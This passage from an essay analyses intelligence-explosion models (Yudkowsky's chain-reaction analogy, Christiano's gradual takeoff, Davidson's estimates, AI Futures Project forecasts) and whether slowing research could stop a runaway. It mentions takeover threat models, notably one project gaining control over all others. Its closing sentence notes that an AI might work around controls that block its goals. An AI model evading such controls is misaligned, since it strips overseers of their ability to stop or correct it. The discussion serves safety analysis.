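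Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Measuring strength in Elo partly explains the contrast in chess and Go, but not in the other three fields. Thorstad also wrote that nobody had proposed a plausible measure of intelligence that consistently grows exponentially. Ten months after his paper appeared, METR introduced its time horizon, which has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, though it measures success at long tasks and not the ability to design better AI.

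Chalmers anticipated part of this problem. His argument works without a single measure of intelligence if improving a narrower ability, such as programming, makes it easier to create systems with more of that ability. Programming ability could then explode by itself, but other abilities would rise with it only if they were linked to it. He considers such a link more plausible for science than for happiness. We would therefore need evidence about those links before treating a takeoff in programming as a takeoff in AI generally.

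Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks concerns duration. By Amdahl's law, a process can become at most ten times as fast if a tenth of it cannot be sped up. Eth and Davidson see possible ways around two bottlenecks, the months needed for training and the computing power needed for experiments. But even if they are wrong and research speeds up only tenfold, it would make a decade of progress every year, as in Ord's example.

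### The same gain at two speeds

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how large the returns are when a system reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He introduces the question with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. It plays the role of 1 + g, so a chain reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1.

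In Fermi's pile, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last (k = 1.0006). The neutron count doubled every two minutes and had risen about 16,000-fold when he shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The reaction was this slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, as the fragments of split atoms decayed. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k by themselves, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,155 generations in either case, but the average generation lasts about a tenth of a second with the late neutrons and less than a ten-thousandth of a second without them.

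Yudkowsky uses k to distinguish three views about intelligence, without claiming that AI resembles uranium. If k is below 1, AI "fizzles", because each improvement leads to smaller ones and progress stops. In his example, returns grow only with the logarithm of the work invested, so a million AI scientists would achieve little more than one. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy. An intelligence explosion corresponds to a *prompt* k well above 1, where an AI could quickly rewrite its software or take over more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

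The word "prompt" implies a premise about duration, but Yudkowsky's main evidence for large returns concerns gain. He argues that human ancestors did not need exponentially more evolution for each substantial increase in intelligence, and that people have never been able to use their inventions to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons. He calls his account of evolution incredibly oversimplified. Even if it is right, it does not show that software changes alone, without new training runs or hardware, could carry an explosion very far, and Ord doubts that they could.

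### Sudden or gradual

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also expects explosive growth, but without a sudden start. He expects AI that slightly accelerates AI research to come first, then AI that accelerates it significantly, and then AI that accelerates it radically. He sees AI as a further step in hyperbolic growth that is already under way. He therefore predicts that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

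*Modelling Continuous Progress* adapts Bostrom's equation to this view. In Bostrom's version, the system starts to improve itself once its intelligence passes a threshold. The adaptation lets the share of intelligence that the system can use for self-improvement rise gradually along an S-curve. If the world economy, which doubles about every 23 years, followed one gradual version of the model, it would double in nine years, then in four, then in about one. Under the sudden version, it would double twice more at 23 years each, then in about a year. These results come from the second set of parameters tried, so they show that Christiano's pattern can occur, but not that it is likely.

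Both versions reach infinity at a finite date, but only the gradual one gives people early warning in economic data. Growth also starts accelerating sooner in the gradual version, so a "slow" takeoff in this sense can bring powerful AI earlier.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson instead describes hunting, farming and industry as successive kinds of exponential growth, each about a hundred times as fast as the one before. Another such step would make growth much faster, but output would not become infinite in a finite time. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson's work on an economy of emulated human brains predicts that world output would double in between a month and a year. That work does not model AI more intelligent than any human, or whether such AI could design a better successor.

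### Fast growth without infinity

Exponential growth can be fast. If capability doubles every month, it grows about a thousandfold in ten months and 4,000-fold in a year. Thorstad says that exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, because a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years at 2% a year and 20 years with a doubling every two years. Those examples show only that growth is slow at those two rates.

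Super-exponential growth can also be slow. World output has followed a roughly hyperbolic path for the past 10,000 years, but for most of that time a person would hardly have noticed any growth within a lifetime.

| Growth | Thousandfold rise | Infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every month | 10 months | never |
| Bostrom's example | just under 18 months | 18 months |
| 2% a year, compounded continuously | 345 years | never |
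| Starts at 2% a year, with p = 1.2 | 187 years | 250 years |

Many of the dangers depend on speed alone. Ord worries that faster progress would widen the gap between the leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that one developer ends up with everything. A developer with a six-month lead is ahead by a factor of 1.4 if capability doubles every year, and by a factor of 64 if it doubles every month. Bostrom likewise argues that a fast or moderate takeoff would probably let one project gain control over all the others, and his argument does not require growth to be singular.

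### How many years of progress in one?

In 2025, Davidson and Houlden estimated how many years of AI progress at the recent pace would fit into a single year once AI has taken over all AI research, counting only improvements in software. They thought there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Their central estimate is therefore a large acceleration, but smaller than Ord's tenfold example.

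These probabilities depend on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which is among the most speculative parts of the estimate. Davidson accepts that a wider range of possible limits would be reasonable and would make the most dramatic explosions more likely.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, has modelled acceleration in two ways. One version of its 2025 forecast assumed that each doubling of METR's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, even if the time between generations of AI never gets shorter.

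In the group's December 2025 model, AI first takes over coding and then the choice of experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. Progress speeds up as AI's research taste improves and slows down as new ideas become harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more computing power. In some simulations, AI goes from automating research to superintelligence within months. In others, the intelligence explosion fades and further progress requires more computing power.

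### Deadlines and warning

A singular model gives a date by which at least one of its assumptions must fail. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbola to the history of world population and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off around 11 billion by 2100. The hyperbola described past growth well, but the date it gave did not predict when growth would slow or how large the population would become.

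Such deadlines are also very sensitive to small errors. All the examples in the next table start with growth of 100% a year.

| Returns exponent, p | Thousandfold rise | Infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 years | never |
| 1.05 | 5.8 years | 20 years |
| 1.1 | 5.0 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 5 years |

Mistaking an exponent of 1.05 for 1.1 makes the predicted date of infinite growth ten years too early, but the predicted date of a thousandfold rise less than one year too early. Ord warns that all these feedback loops are extremely sensitive near their thresholds, while measurements of intelligence are rough. We can therefore forecast when AI will reach a particular level more reliably than when, or whether, growth will become infinite.

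The amount of warning depends on both how much each generation gains and how long it lasts. On Bostrom's smooth curve, intelligence rises from 100 to 1,000 times its starting level in the last week. In the version with six-month generations, people have half a year to study each system before the next one arrives, but the gaps between systems are much larger, with the last three at about 53, 800 and 170,000 times the starting level. Ord points out that larger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power. If generations became shorter while the gains stayed small, there would be many intermediate systems but little time to learn from any of them.

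### Can people stop a runaway by slowing it?

In a continuous model with p above 1, slowing research only delays the deadline. In the case with p = 1.2 and a deadline of five years, halving the speed of research at the start moves the deadline to ten years. Halving it at the end of year 4 moves the deadline only to six years. To remove the deadline, people would have to reduce p to 1 or below, so that greater capability no longer raised the proportional growth rate.

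In a stepwise model, requiring four weeks of testing in every generation would also remove the deadline, but capability might still rise enormously because the gain per generation can keep growing. A stricter limit would cap the growth rate itself. If capability may rise by no more than 10% a month, it can at most roughly triple in a year, however good the systems become at research. At that rate it would still pass a hundred times its starting level in just over four years, so this limit too only delays the arrival of far superhuman AI.

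To end growth, people have to reduce the gain. Fermi started the reaction by pulling out a rod that absorbed neutrons, and to stop it he had to bring k back below 1. He could do this because the late neutrons gave him minutes to act. Had the neutron count doubled every tenth of a second, it would have risen a thousandfold in one second. A minimum generation time could similarly give people time to decide whether to let the next generation begin. But Yudkowsky notes that uranium bricks do not try to push a control rod back out, while an AI might look for ways around anything that blocked its goals.
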